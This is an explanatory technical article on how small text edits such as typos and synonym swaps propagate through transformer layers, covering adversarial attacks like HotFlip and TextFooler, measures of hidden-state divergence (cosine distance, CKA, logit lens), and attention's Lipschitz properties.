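# How Small Changes to Text Travel Through a Transformer's Layers, and Whether Hidden-State Divergence Predicts Adversarial Failure

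## Edited inputs, hidden states and what counts as failure

Nearly all current language models use a neural network design called the transformer. It turns a text into a series of vectors and recomputes them layer by layer, and the last layer's vectors determine the answer. A small edit to the text, such as a typo or a synonym, sometimes turns a correct answer into a wrong one, and an attacker can search for such edits. Research on this weakness has mostly dealt with inputs and outputs. More recently, researchers have run a model on both the original and the edited text and measured how far apart the two sets of vectors are at each layer.

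Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) give an example in *TextAttack*, a paper on a software library for generating such edits. A sentiment classifier built on BERT, an early transformer from Google, labels "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. Replacing "Perfect" with "Spotless" changes the label to negative, with 100% confidence. Most readers would see the same praise in both sentences. The edit passes through a handful of computations before the classifier outputs the wrong label.

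### From letters to tokens

A language model comes with a tokenizer, a fixed program that splits text into tokens. These are whole words, pieces of words or single characters, all from a set vocabulary. Each token has a number that picks out one row in the embedding table, a table of learned vectors. As Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) explain in *TokSuite*, most tokenizers work as compressors, giving a common word its own token and splitting a rarer string into several.

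A single typo can therefore change more than one vector. The tokenizer of Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta, has a single token for "doctor" but splits "doctro" into three, "do", "ct" and "ro". GPT-4o's tokenizer splits it into two. The embedding for "doctor" is replaced by embeddings of fragments that appeared mostly in other words during training. Every later token also shifts by one or two positions, so the clean and edited runs no longer line up token by token, which makes it harder to subtract one from the other.

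A typo may hurt performance by misspelling a word or by changing how the tokenizer splits it. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) reports that models generally do better on inputs in which no word breaks into several tokens, but words that break are also rarer, and the questions containing them may be harder. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) use a control to separate splitting from misspelling. Their typo turns "young" into "youneg", which the tokenizer splits into "you" and "neg". Their control keeps the correct spelling but forces the split "y" and "oung", so both versions have the same number of tokens and only one has an error. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) also distinguishes changing the split alone from changing the visible text.

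An edit can cause failure even when it doesn't split a word into more tokens. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models of about a billion parameters each, with the same architecture, data source and training budget but different tokenizers. Changing "week" to "weak" in "The number of days in a week is" caused six of them to fail, although both words exist as single tokens. Working on raw bytes, which avoids splitting words into unfamiliar tokens, doesn't solve the problem either. The byte-level model lost only 4% of its accuracy on English spelling and grammar errors, compared with 11% for the average model, but it lost 14% on English typos and similar noise, compared with 15% for the average model.

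### Through the layers

After the embedding table, each token has one vector, and that vector is the start of the token's residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds. The value of the sum after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. Each layer makes two additions, one from attention and one from a feed-forward network. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes this as

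$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\mathrm{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\mathrm{FFN}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, and the two $\Delta$ terms are the updates from attention (MHA, for multi-head attention) and from the feed-forward network (FFN).

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads. For the token at position $i$, a head assigns a weight to every position it can attend to, with the weights adding up to one. It multiplies the vector at each of those positions by a learned matrix and adds the weighted total to the stream at $i$ (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). A head in a GPT-type model can attend to position $i$ and everything before it, while a head in BERT can attend to the whole sentence. An edit can therefore reach other tokens in two ways.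 It changes the vector that a head takes from the edited word, and it changes the weights, including those on unedited words, since a larger weight on one position leaves less for the others.

The feed-forward network processes each position separately, applying a matrix multiplication, a nonlinear function on every entry, and another matrix multiplication. Only attention reads from other positions, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains. In a GPT-type model, attention cannot read later positions, so the words before an edit keep exactly the hidden states they had in the clean run. If the edit doesn't change the number of tokens, differences reach the words after it only through attention.

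Before each of these two steps, current models normalize the hidden state. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm, which the Llama models use, skips the subtraction. With either method, the step that follows responds almost entirely to the hidden state's direction rather than its length. If that length grows with depth, a difference of fixed size between two runs therefore has a smaller effect in later layers.

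Write a tilde for the edited run, and let $\Delta_\ell$ stand for everything layer $\ell$ adds. Subtracting the clean run from the edited one, at a position that the two runs share, gives

$$\tilde h_L - h_L = (\tilde h_0 - h_0) + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (\tilde\Delta_\ell - \Delta_\ell)$$

Because the residual stream is a sum, the difference between the embeddings of "Perfect" and "Spotless" stays in it to the last layer unless some layer adds a vector that cancels it. A small initial difference can also grow if successive layers respond to it by adding different vectors from those they added for the original text.

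The model normalizes the final hidden state once more and multiplies it by an output matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. A sentiment classifier instead has one score for each label, and "Spotless" flips the label because the difference in the last vector puts the "negative" score above the "positive" one. A much larger difference that raised both scores equally would leave the probabilities and the label unchanged.

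### Kinds of edit

In this literature, a perturbation is any small edit to the input, whatever its cause. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) define six kinds and apply each to Wikipedia passages at a rate $p$. The last column below gives GPT-2's negative log-likelihood, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text, at a rate of 5%. On clean text it is 3.92.

| Edit | Procedure | Number of tokens | Negative log-likelihood at 5% |
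|---|---|---|---|
| Character substitution | Replace characters with random letters, digits or punctuation | Can change | 6.10 |
| Keyboard typo | Replace characters with a neighbouring key | Can change | 5.91 |
| Token substitution | Replace tokens with random ones from the vocabulary | Stays the same | 4.81 |
| Word substitution | Replace words with random alphabetic tokens | Can change | 4.67 |
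| Shuffling | Reorder the tokens inside one stretch of text | Stays the same | 4.37 |
| Synonym substitution | Replace words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database | Can change | 4.21 |

The ranking needs careful interpretation because changing 5% of characters affects far more words than changing 5% of words. If each letter has a 5% chance of changing, about 23% of five-letter words will contain at least one error. The order also depends on the rate. At 30%, the figure is 8.57 for random tokens and 7.21 for random characters.

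*Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (Labiosa, Buff and colleagues, 2026) uses a different set of edits: typos, misreadings typical of scanned text, stray whitespace, swapped upper and lower case, speech-like spellings and homophones. Like the six in the table, these edits are generated at random, without any information about the model. The remaining kind of edit is chosen because it makes a particular model perform worse.

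### How an attacker chooses

Two methods from the late 2010s set the pattern for attacks on text. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, assumed an attacker with full access to the model's parameters. Their method represents each character as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks which character it is. Changing a character from $a$ to $b$ moves the 1 from one entry to another. The gradient of the loss $J$ (the model's error on the right label) with respect to those entries then gives an estimate of the damage:

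$$\text{estimated rise in loss} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij}}^{(b)} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij}}^{(a)}$$

for character $j$ of word $i$. One forward and one backward pass through the network score every possible replacement at every position, where trial and error would need a forward pass for each. To combine several edits, HotFlip runs a beam search, which keeps the most promising partial combinations and extends them. The estimate is a straight-line approximation, and a whole letter is a big step to take along a straight line, but it worked well enough. Turning "mood" into "mooP" moved a news story from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech" at 95%. With a budget of 10% of the characters, the attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of texts, even counting only errors made with 90% confidence. Human accuracy on the edited texts fell by less than two percentage points.

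Whole words were harder to attack. Replacing "good" with "bad" should change a review's sentiment label, so Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only replacements with similar embeddings and the same part of speech. Under those rules, they found successful edits for only 41 reviews, 2% of those the model had classified correctly. Neither of the models they attacked was a transformer.

TextFooler, the method behind the "Spotless" example, needs no gradients. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) let the attacker see only the model's predictions and confidence. The method deletes each word in turn and ranks the words by how far each deletion lowers the confidence in the right label. Starting with the top-ranked word, it gathers up to 50 near-synonyms and discards any that have the wrong part of speech or that change the sentence too much according to a separate sentence encoder.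 If any remaining candidates flip the label, TextFooler takes the one closest in meaning and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that lowers the confidence most and goes on to the next word. BERT's accuracy on short movie reviews fell from 86.0% to 11.5%, with about one word in six changed. Whether such swaps preserve the meaning is disputed, and *Elephant in the Room* (2020) found that attacks tend to become more successful at the expense of preserving the original sentiment.

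### Noise is not attack

Jin and colleagues also ran the attack on randomly picked words, keeping the share of changed words and the rest of the procedure the same. Accuracy on the movie reviews then fell only to 68.3%. On news topics, it was 80.8% with random positions and 12.5% with positions the attack chose. This comparison understates the gap between random and adversarial edits, because the random version still searched for the most harmful synonym at each position.

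For noise, we measure the probability that a randomly drawn edit makes the model fail. For an attack, we measure whether any permitted edit does, so a model that rarely fails under noise can still be vulnerable to attack. Suppose each word in a 20-word sentence has 50 candidate replacements, which gives 1,000 possible one-word edits. If exactly one of them flips the answer, a random edit will flip it once in a thousand tries on average, while an attacker who checks them all will always succeed.

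Chan and colleagues isolated the effect of the choice of replacement token in GPT-2 and in Qwen2.5, a newer family of open models from Alibaba. They picked token positions at random, used gradients to shortlist 50 replacements for each, ran the model on those, and kept the most damaging one. As a control, they put a random token at each of the same positions. The selected tokens damaged the output more than the random ones in all six models tested, so the number and position of the edits cannot explain the difference.

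Some experiments fall between targeted and random edits. Tsuji and colleagues used gradients to find the most important words, then inserted a random letter or digit. One such typo usually left the answer correct. On questions that models from Google's open Gemma 2 family had always got right without the typo, the 2-billion-parameter model still answered 86% correctly with it, and the 27-billion-parameter model 95%.

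The difference between random and adversarial edits matters for evidence about hidden states because much of the layer-by-layer work uses noise. Labiosa and colleagues say that they do not construct worst-case inputs. They count a failure when a model answers the clean example correctly and the perturbed one wrongly. Such an event is a flip, whatever caused the edit. An adversarial failure is a flip caused by an edit that someone chose to produce the error and that should have left the right answer unchanged. Readers often take results on flips under noise as results on adversarial failure, but they may not carry over. A random edit moves the hidden states in an arbitrary direction, and most of that movement may not affect the output. An attacker selects edits that change the output, and could well find one that moves the hidden states rather little.

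### Three claims in one

Divergence is the distance between the hidden states of the clean and perturbed runs at a given layer, and it can be computed in several ways. It is appealing to measure because it takes two runs of the model and requires neither a correct answer to compare against nor a search for attacks. The common assumption that large divergence is a bad sign combines three claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

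One claim about inputs is that if we apply the same kind of perturbation to many questions that a model answers correctly, the questions whose hidden states move furthest should be the ones it then gets wrong. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) tests this directly by using divergence measures to predict which examples fail under meaning-preserving edits. If the claim held, a monitor could flag risky inputs before anyone saw a wrong answer.

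Another idea is that the layer with the greatest divergence is the layer responsible for the failure. As Labiosa and colleagues point out, "responsible" is ambiguous. It could mean the layer that the perturbation moves most, the layer where restoring the clean hidden state also restores the right answer, or the layer where a small trained add-on can best compensate for the damage. Engineers who use divergence to decide where to intervene assume that these are all the same layer.

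The last concerns whole models: if two models are given the same perturbed text, the one whose hidden states diverge more should be more fragile. This places the greatest demands on the measurement, because divergence must be comparable across models that differ in tokenizer, width, depth and the typical size of their hidden states. Chan and colleagues left out cross-model comparisons for one of their similarity scores because the layer counts differed and the positions did not reliably match. Divergence could rank the inputs of one model quite well and still not show which of two models is more fragile.

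## How the divergence between two runs is measured

A 50-token text produces 50 hidden states at every layer, each with 768 entries in the smallest GPT-2. To plot divergence against depth, researchers must reduce the clean and perturbed vectors at each layer to a single number. Recent papers do this in at least five ways, and on the same pair of runs one measure can rise with depth while another falls.

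### Distance, relative distance and angle

The simplest measure is the Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between the clean state $h_\ell$ and the perturbed state $\tilde h_\ell$ of one token at layer $\ell$:

$$\lVert \tilde h_\ell - h_\ell \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_i (\tilde h_{\ell,i} - h_{\ell,i})^2}$$

Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, used Euclidean distance to follow single-token swaps through a BERT sentiment classifier. They also tried the sum of the absolute differences and the largest single difference. Over 500 movie reviews, the tokens whose replacement shifts the embeddings least were nearly the same under all three norms, with correlations of 0.99. The choice of norm seems to matter much less than whether one normalizes the result.

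Relative distance divides it by the length of the clean vector, $\lVert \tilde h_\ell - h_\ell \rVert / \lVert h_\ell \rVert$. Cosine distance uses only the angle between the two vectors:

$$1 - \cos(h_\ell, \tilde h_\ell) = 1 - \frac{h_\ell \cdot \tilde h_\ell}{\lVert h_\ell \rVert \, \lVert \tilde h_\ell \rVert}$$

Cosine distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite ones. Some small vectors show how the three measures differ.

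| Clean | Perturbed | Euclidean distance | Relative distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | (10, 1) | 1 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| (100, 0) | (100, 10) | 10 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 10) | (0, 1, 10) | 1.41 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

Multiplying both vectors in the top row by ten raises the Euclidean distance tenfold and leaves the other two measures where they were. Something like this happens inside real models. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* is one of several papers to find that the length of the residual stream grows roughly exponentially with depth. In Llama-3.2-1B, *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) puts the rise in mean length at about a hundredfold. The reason lies in how lengths add up. If a layer adds an update $f$ to a stream $r$, then

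$$\lVert r + f \rVert^2 = \lVert r \rVert^2 + 2\, r \cdot f + \lVert f \rVert^2$$

If each update is half as long as the stream it joins, an update at right angles to the stream multiplies the stream's length by about 1.12, and 16 such updates multiply it by about 6. An update in the same direction as the stream multiplies the length by 1.5, and 16 of those multiply it by more than 600. Ferrando and colleagues add that the matrices that write into the stream grow with depth at a similar rate, while the matrices that read from it stay about the same size.

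This growth depends on where a model normalizes. Most current models normalize only the copy of the stream that each step reads, so normalization never shrinks the stream itself, as *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) points out. BERT normalizes the sum after every addition, so the distances that Conti and colleagues measured are less affected by this growth. In a Llama or Qwen model, the Euclidean distance between two runs may rise tenfold from one layer to a later one only because the vectors are ten times longer.

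The next layer works on a normalized state, so dividing by the length, or using the angle, brings the measure closer to what that layer receives. However, cosine distance ignores differences in length, which can matter later. For example, the cosine distance between (10, 0) and (20, 0) is 0. If a layer adds the same update, (0, 10), to both, they become (10, 10) and (20, 10), and the cosine distance rises to 0.05. A plot would show divergence appearing at that layer even though it changed both runs in the same way.

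Growth rates in cosine distance also need to be converted before they are compared with growth rates in relative distance. For a small angle $\theta$ in radians, $1 - \cos\theta$ is about $\theta^2/2$, so doubling a small shift roughly quadruples the cosine distance. A fourfold rise in cosine distance in one paper may therefore reflect the same behaviour as a twofold rise in relative distance in another.

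### A few very large coordinates

In the table's last row, both vectors have a third coordinate of 10. The Euclidean distance does not change, because the shared coordinate cancels in the subtraction, but the cosine distance drops from 1 to 0.01. By cosine distance, the vectors are now almost identical, even though their first two coordinates have nothing in common.

Hidden states share large components. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) measured the cosine similarity between randomly chosen words in GPT-2 and found about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, rising to nearly 1 in the last layer. A cosine distance of 0.05 is therefore small in the middle of that network, where unrelated words are about 0.4 apart, but could be large at the end. The larger shared components would make two runs seem to converge in the last layers even if the runs stayed equally different in every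 other respect.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the effect to a few coordinates, which they call rogue dimensions. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, $u_i v_i / (\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert)$, so they could compute each coordinate's share of the total. In two late layers of XLNet, a 2019 language model, one of the 768 coordinates accounted for more than 99% of the average similarity between random words. In XLNet's final layer, that coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77.

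A large coordinate that varies a lot dominates cosine distance, because differences in the distance then come mostly from that coordinate, whereas a large coordinate that never varies would only compress the scale. To test for this, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the coordinates that contributed most and measured how much of the variance in the original similarities the rest could explain. At the embedding layer of GPT-2, deleting five made almost no difference. At the last layer, deleting one left 82% of the variance explained, and deleting three left 23%. In the last layer of XLNet and the next-to-last layer of BERT, deleting a single coordinate left less than 5%. Cosine distance therefore measures the whole vector in an early layer but little more than a few coordinates in a late one. Euclidean distance gave similar results.

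This is a problem because the models do not rely mainly on those few coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel set one coordinate at a time to zero and measured how far the model's predictions moved. The coordinates that dominated cosine similarity did not dominate the predictions in any of the four models they tested, though the mismatch was milder in BERT. They recommend standardizing each coordinate by subtracting its average over a corpus and dividing by its standard deviation. After this step, cosine similarity matched human judgments of word similarity more closely.

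Newer models still have large coordinates, and deleting them has risks. Roh, Cho and Kim argue in *Embracing Anisotropy* that these coordinates are functional parts of the network, specialized by subject area, rather than artifacts to remove. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025) reports that most of the unusually large, or outlier, coordinates in the last layer of Pythia-12b, an open research model, are not outliers in earlier layers. A sudden jump or fall in divergence at the last layer may therefore come from new outliers, so a careful study would show the divergence curve with and without standardization.

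### Averaging over tokens

The measures so far compare one token's vectors. Labiosa and colleagues average the hidden states over all tokens before taking the cosine, a step known as mean pooling. They call the result Layer-Wise Representation Divergence, or LRD:

$$\mathrm{LRD}(\ell) = 1 - \cos\left(\bar h_\ell, \bar{\tilde h}_\ell\right), \qquad \bar h_\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} h_{\ell,t}$$

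where $n$ is the number of tokens, which may differ between the clean and the perturbed text.

Two numbers then summarize the curve over depth. The slope is the linear trend of LRD across layers, positive if divergence tends to build up. The recovery rate is the share of the initial divergence that has gone by the last layer:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\mathrm{LRD}(0) - \mathrm{LRD}(\text{last})}{\mathrm{LRD}(0)}$$

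If LRD falls from 0.10 to 0.04, the recovery rate is 60%. If it rises from 0.02 to 0.10, the rate is −400%. Labiosa and colleagues report rates of exactly 0.0% for several edits in models whose divergence grows with depth, where one would expect negative values. They may have set negative values to zero, although their definition includes no such step. The slope and the recovery rate can also both miss changes in the middle layers. If a curve climbs from 0.02 to 0.10 at the halfway point and falls back symmetrically to 0.02, both are zero. The recovery rate also depends on how far the edit moved the embeddings before the first transformer layer, because it divides by the divergence at layer 0.

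Pooling by averaging reduces the measured effect of a small edit. If one token's hidden state among fifty changes and the others don't, the average moves by a fiftieth of that change. The effect on cosine distance depends on how similar the hidden states' directions are. If all fifty point in nearly the same direction, the average is as long as any one of them, the relative shift shrinks fiftyfold, and the cosine distance shrinks by a factor of about 2,500. If they are at right angles to each other, the average is shorter by a factor of about seven, and the cosine distance shrinks only fiftyfold. In either case, the same edit gives a lower LRD in a longer question, so comparisons across inputs should hold length constant or adjust for it.

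Pooling can also make an edit's effect seem to grow when it has only spread to other tokens, which attention causes as depth increases. Suppose that in a fifty-token text, only the edited token's hidden state has moved at layer 1, and by layer 20 all fifty have moved by that same amount in the same direction. The average has then moved fifty times as far, though no token has moved farther than the edited one did at layer 1. If the fifty shifts point in unrelated directions, the average rises only about sevenfold, and shifts in opposite directions cancel out. Separate curves for the edited token and the last token can distinguish growth from spread, which a pooled curve cannot do.

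### Comparing the arrangement of the tokens

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares how the tokens of each run lie relative to one another. Subtract the average hidden state from every token's state, then take the dot product of every pair of tokens. This gives one table of similarities for the clean run and one for the perturbed run, and CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables. With the centered states as the rows of matrices $A$ and $\tilde A$, the linear version, which nearly everyone uses, is

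$$\mathrm{CKA}(A, \tilde A) = \frac{\lVert A^\top \tilde A \rVert_F^2}{\lVert A^\top A \rVert_F \, \lVert \tilde A^\top \tilde A \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and a lower score means more divergence.

Rescaling all the vectors of a run by the same factor leaves CKA unchanged, so growing norms are not a problem here. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that rotating them all together also leaves it unchanged. This is useful for comparing two separately trained networks, whose coordinates are not expected to match, but it is a drawback for comparing two runs of one network. The next layer applies the same fixed matrices to both runs, so an edit that rotated every hidden state in the same way, or moved them all by the same vector,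 could change the output a great deal while CKA stayed at 1.

CKA can also fall when little of importance has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens when part of a set of vectors shifts relative to the rest. Let $X$ be the centered set and $S$ a part of it that holds a share $\rho$ of the vectors, at most half. As the size of the shift goes to infinity, the CKA between the original and the shifted set approaches

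$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \cdot \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}_{x \in S}[x] \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}_{x \in X}\left[\lVert x \rVert^2\right]} \cdot \sqrt{\dim(X)}$$

where $\dim(X)$ estimates how many directions the vectors are effectively spread over. Suppose a text has 128 tokens spread over 25 effective directions, and one token of typical length moves very far. The formula gives 1/127 times 5, or about 0.04. By that score the runs have almost nothing in common, yet 127 of the 128 hidden states are identical. Pooling would have diluted the same token's contribution.

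Davari and colleagues experimented on image classifiers. In one experiment, they took a network's last-layer vectors for 10,000 images and moved a group of them in a direction that crossed no class boundary. CKA between the two versions fell towards 0, although a linear classifier could still sort both with over 90% accuracy. In another, they retrained a network until the CKA values between its own layers formed pictures, including a Christmas tree and a carrot. Its accuracy started at 85.9% and never fell below 85.3%. They add that some of these transformations may be rare in practice, and they advise using several measures together. Later papers raise further theoretical doubts. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks can compute the same function and still have a linear CKA arbitrarily close to zero, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that two sets of representations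 can rank all distances in the same order and still fail a test based on CKA.

Small samples, by contrast, inflate the score. Two sets of 128 independent random vectors in 768 dimensions have an expected CKA of about 0.86. Each vector's dot product with itself is much larger than its dot products with the others, so the two tables of dot products match along the diagonal. Real hidden states occupy far fewer directions, which lowers this baseline. Still, a CKA of 0.9 between two runs on a short passage is hard to interpret without knowing the CKA of unrelated passages.

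Chan and colleagues combine CKA with a measure of intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which a cloud of points varies locally. Their estimator, TwoNN, needs only the distances from each token's hidden state to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, $r_1$ and $r_2$:

$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln\left(r_2^{(i)} / r_1^{(i)}\right)}$$

for $N$ points. In many dimensions, most of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, so the second neighbour is hardly farther away than the nearest one. If it is typically about 10% farther, the estimate is roughly 10, and if it is 1% farther, roughly 100.

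Chan and colleagues report the dimension estimate for the perturbed run minus that for the clean run. The estimate uses ratios of distances, so a uniform change in norm has no effect. Tokens do not need to be matched between runs, but the measure also does not record how far any token moved. If the entire cloud shifted to a distant part of the space and kept its dimension, the measure would show no change.

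### Comparing predictions

All of these measures treat directions in the hidden state alike, apart from the accidental weight of large coordinates. The logit lens takes into account what the model can express. It applies the model's output matrix $W_U$ to an intermediate state and so reads that state as a next-token prediction, $p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h_\ell)$. *Fragile Reasoning* uses this formula, and many implementations first apply the model's final normalization. The distance between the clean prediction $p$ and the perturbed prediction $q$ is then their Jensen-Shannon divergence:

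$$\mathrm{JSD}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v p_v \ln\frac{p_v}{m_v} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v q_v \ln\frac{q_v}{m_v}, \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. It is 0 for identical predictions and about 0.69 for predictions that share no tokens.

*Fragile Reasoning* also records the first divergence layer, which is the earliest layer at which the most probable token differs between the runs. It derives an index of how persistently divergence grows from the Jensen-Shannon curve. A change in the top token does not always come with a large Jensen-Shannon divergence. For example, if there are only two possible tokens and their probabilities go from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.6, the top token changes and the divergence is 0.02. If they go from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.7 and 0.3, the top token stays the same and the divergence is almost 0.10.

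The logit lens is weakest in the early and middle layers, because training only requires the last layer's states to produce sensible predictions when multiplied by the output matrix. Earlier states may hold information in directions that later layers use but that barely affect the logit-lens predictions. Two runs could therefore already differ in a way that will decide the answer while their logit-lens predictions agree. A late rise in this measure can mean either that the runs separated late or that an earlier difference only then began to affect the predictions.

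### When the tokens do not line up

Euclidean distance, per-token cosine distance and CKA all require matching tokens in one run to tokens in the other. When a typo such as "doctro" shifts the later tokens to new positions, subtracting position 40 in one run from position 40 in the other compares different words. The distance would be large even if the typo had no effect on how the model processed those words. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each absolute position to the embeddings, so the shift also changes the starting state of every later token.

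To compute CKA between the clean and perturbed runs, Chan and colleagues keep only passages of at least 128 tokens and cut both versions to 128, so that the two matrices have the same shape. They rank coordinates by variance in the clean run and delete the top five from both runs to limit the influence of outliers. They also leave out layer 0, since it reflects the changed embedding directly. Truncation fixes only the shape, and they warn that their CKA values for character, typo, word and synonym edits mix changes in the representations with changes in tokenization. Random token swaps and shuffling avoid this problem, though positions within a shuffled stretch still hold different words in the two runs. The outlier step also misses coordinates that become extreme only in the perturbed run.

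The surest way to keep token positions matched between the two runs is to replace one token with one token, as Conti and colleagues do, but this rules out most real typos. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* appends the same continuation to two different prompts and compares the runs only at its tokens. *Fragile Reasoning* compares the runs at the answer token, which allows edits such as "$5" to "5 dollars" but leaves out differences at other positions. Labiosa and colleagues' averaging also needs no matching, but a word that an error splits into three tokens contributes three entries to the average. For typos, one could also exclude the edited word and match the remaining tokens by their text.

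### The control that gives the number a scale

Even with well-aligned tokens and a suitable measure, a divergence of 0.03 is meaningful only in comparison with the divergence that an ordinary edit of the same size causes at the same layer. Conti and colleagues found that replacing a rare word, even with its nearest neighbour in the embedding table, moves the embeddings further than replacing a common one. An attack that targets rare words would therefore start with a larger divergence than a random edit elsewhere in the sentence, whether or not it caused a failure. Chan and colleagues' position-matched control deals with this, but it draws its tokens uniformly from the vocabulary, so a stricter version would also match how common the replacement is and how far it moves the embedding.

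A report of divergence should specify the measure, any treatment of outlier coordinates, and whether the measure pools over tokens or uses a particular one. It should also explain how tokens are matched when an edit changes their number, and plot the matched random edit on the same axes. If the report makes a claim about failure, it should also plot edits that leave the answer correct, because readers can't tell from failures alone whether they diverged more than the other cases.

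## How much one layer can enlarge a small change

The distance between two runs at a given layer depends on how each earlier layer changed the difference it received. Mathematicians usually study the worst case, which is the largest factor by which a layer can increase a small distance between two inputs. For some parts of a transformer, this factor is a fixed number that can be calculated from the weights, but for attention it depends on the input.

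### The Jacobian and the Lipschitz constant

Suppose a function $f$ turns one vector into another. Its Jacobian at $x$, written $J(x)$, is a matrix with a row for each entry of the output and a column for each entry of the input. Each element is the derivative of that output entry with respect to that input entry. For a very small change $\delta$,

$$f(x + \delta) - f(x) \approx J(x)\,\delta$$

How much the change grows depends on its direction. Take the Jacobian

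$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

A change of 0.01 in the first input entry becomes 0.03, while the same change in the second becomes 0.005. No change in any direction grows by more than a factor of 3. This maximum growth factor is the Jacobian's largest singular value, also called its spectral norm, $\lVert J \rVert_2$.

The Lipschitz constant extends the idea to changes of any size. It is the smallest number $K$ for which

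$$\lVert f(x) - f(y) \rVert \le K \lVert x - y \rVert$$

holds for every pair of inputs. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, contrast the function tanh, whose slope never exceeds 1, with the exponential function, which gets steeper without limit and so has no finite constant. For a differentiable function, the constant is the largest value that $\lVert J(x) \rVert_2$ approaches anywhere in the domain. The local Lipschitz constant at $x$ is $\lVert J(x) \rVert_2$ itself, the largest growth factor for very small changes around that one input.

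A transformer layer receives $n$ token vectors, so here $x$ stands for all of them together. The distance between two such inputs is usually the square root of the sum of squared distances between corresponding token vectors. A layer can therefore increase the distance by enlarging the difference at one token or by making more tokens differ.

### Why attention has no fixed limit

To get its weights, an attention head scores every pair of tokens and applies softmax to each token's scores. Its output for token $i$ is

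$$f_i(x) = V \sum_{j=1}^{n} P_{ij}\, x_j, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{\exp(x_i^\top A\, x_j)}{\sum_{k} \exp(x_i^\top A\, x_k)}$$

The matrix $A$ combines the head's learned query and key matrices, which determine the scores, and $V$ is the value matrix, which determines what the head copies. Kim and colleagues proved that this function has no finite Lipschitz constant if the token vectors can be arbitrarily long.

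Their argument is easiest to follow when each token is a single number. Let $A = V = 1$, and let the three tokens be $0$, $s$ and $-s$. Moving the first token from 0 to $t$ changes its output to

$$f_1(t) = \frac{t\,e^{t^2} + s\,e^{st} - s\,e^{-st}}{e^{t^2} + e^{st} + e^{-st}}$$

At $t = 0$, all three scores are zero, each token gets a weight of one third, and the output is 0. The derivative at that point is

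$$f_1'(0) = \frac{1 + 2s^2}{3}$$

The $1/3$ comes from the first token's own value, which makes up a third of the average. The rest comes from the weights. As $t$ increases, the weight on $s$ rises at a rate of $s/3$ and the weight on $-s$ falls at the same rate. The head multiplies these weights by the values $s$ and $-s$, so the two changes together add $2s^2/3$ to the derivative. The derivative is 1 at $s = 1$, 67 at $s = 10$ and 6,667 at $s = 100$. Since $s$ can be as large as we like, the derivative has no upper bound.

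The term $2s^2/3$ is the variance of the three tokens. Kim and colleagues show that, in general, the derivative contains the variance of the tokens under the attention weights, so a head is most sensitive when it spreads its attention over tokens that are far apart. The proof also covers vectors of any dimension and several heads. Adding bias terms to the queries and keys doesn't remove the problem. A GPT-type model can have it too, since the last token in a text attends to all the others.

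The unlimited growth in attention comes from multiplying tokens by one another to get the scores and then multiplying the weights by the tokens again. Softmax's effect is limited. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) corrects earlier papers that gave its Lipschitz constant as 1, when the true value is 1/2. *Softmax is $1/2$-Lipschitz* (2025) perturbed real attention scores and found factors of up to 0.4999 in GPT-2 and 0.4995 in Qwen3, so trained models operate close to the steepest part of the function.

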